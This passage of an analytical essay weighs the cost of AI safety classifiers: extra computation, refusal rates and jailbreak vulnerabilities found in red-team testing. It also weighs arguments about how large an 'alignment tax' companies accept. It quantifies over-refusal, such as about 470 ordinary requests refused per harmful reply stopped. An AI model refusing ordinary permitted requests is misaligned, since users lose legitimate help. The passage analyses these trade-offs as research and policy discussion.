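The 3.5% is a share of the previous generation's extra computation, not of the main model's. If that generation added about 24%, as in the 2025 paper, the new system adds less than 1%. It beats the previous generation on all three measures. But it refuses slightly more traffic than the version with a small classifier first, so neither of the two is better on every measure. By endorsing the new production system, the team accepted about one more refusal per 10,000 requests in return for an eightfold cut in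 computation.

The evidence for lower costs is stronger than the evidence for better protection. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about four on average, and one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the rate for the team's own version of the previous generation was only 0.073%.

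Even so, these classifiers do far better than steering by the measure used in the worked example. If 100 of every 10 million requests are attacks, and the 2025 classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 5%, they would stop 81 harmful replies and refuse 38,000 ordinary requests. That is about 470 refusals for each harmful reply stopped. Steering with the probe would degrade about 1.1 million replies for each harmful reply stopped. A refusal may be worse for the user than a degraded answer, but not thousands of times worse. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because they guard a narrow subject that few ordinary users ask about, while Stickland's attack set also covered crimes and several kinds of bias.

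### How large a loss is acceptable?

One position is that developers won't adopt a burdensome safeguard, however good it is. Leike argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that such burdens hinder the adoption of alignment methods, and that companies in a highly competitive market can't accept large ones. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, raised the related worry that unaligned AI systems will outcompete aligned ones. A safeguard can make a system less competitive in all three ways, since refusals can worsen its performance, extra computation can raise its cost and months of testing can delay its release.

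The history of the classifiers partly supports this position. Leike co-authored both classifier papers, and the second treats a 23% increase in computation as an obstacle to deployment, even at a company that invests heavily in safety. A company also has a reason to accept less loss than would be best for everyone, because it loses the customers it refuses, while most of the harm from a weapon would fall on people who have never used its product.

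The opposing position is that a large loss is acceptable where a failure would be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to a summary by the financial site LongPort, he fears that if malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, someone will eventually use it. Anthropic therefore keeps its classifiers against biological weapons, although they raise the cost of running its models by about 5%.

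In the worked example, the 2025 classifiers refuse about 470 ordinary requests for each harmful reply they stop. Suppose that a mass-casualty attack is as bad as 10 billion refused requests. The classifiers would then be worthwhile even if only one harmful reply in 10 million led to such an attack. Nobody has measured how bad an attack is relative to a refusal, or how often harmful replies lead to attacks, but the argument is powerful because its conclusion holds over a very wide range of guesses.

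The same reasoning could justify almost any loss, but its supporters don't take it that far. Anthropic's first classifiers refused 44% of traffic to guard against weapons of mass destruction, and its researchers rejected that as impractical. One good reason is that a version that refused fewer requests stopped most attacks, so the extra refusals would have to be justified by the few additional attacks they prevented. The same is true of steering every request instead of only the flagged ones. So the examples of a company accepting a loss to prevent a catastrophe involve fairly small losses, and they don't show that any company would accept a large one.

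The two positions are compatible, since a safeguard can do society much more good than harm and still put a company at too great a disadvantage against competitors that do without it. Competition can also reduce the benefit. If an attacker whom one company blocks can get the same help from another company's model, the first company's users have a less useful model and the public gains little. Rules that apply to every developer would reduce both problems. Amodei, in LongPort's summary, calls for the whole industry to be more open about risky model behaviour and for governments to begin with laws on transparency. Such laws would let outsiders see which companies use safeguards, but would not by themselves require any company to use them.
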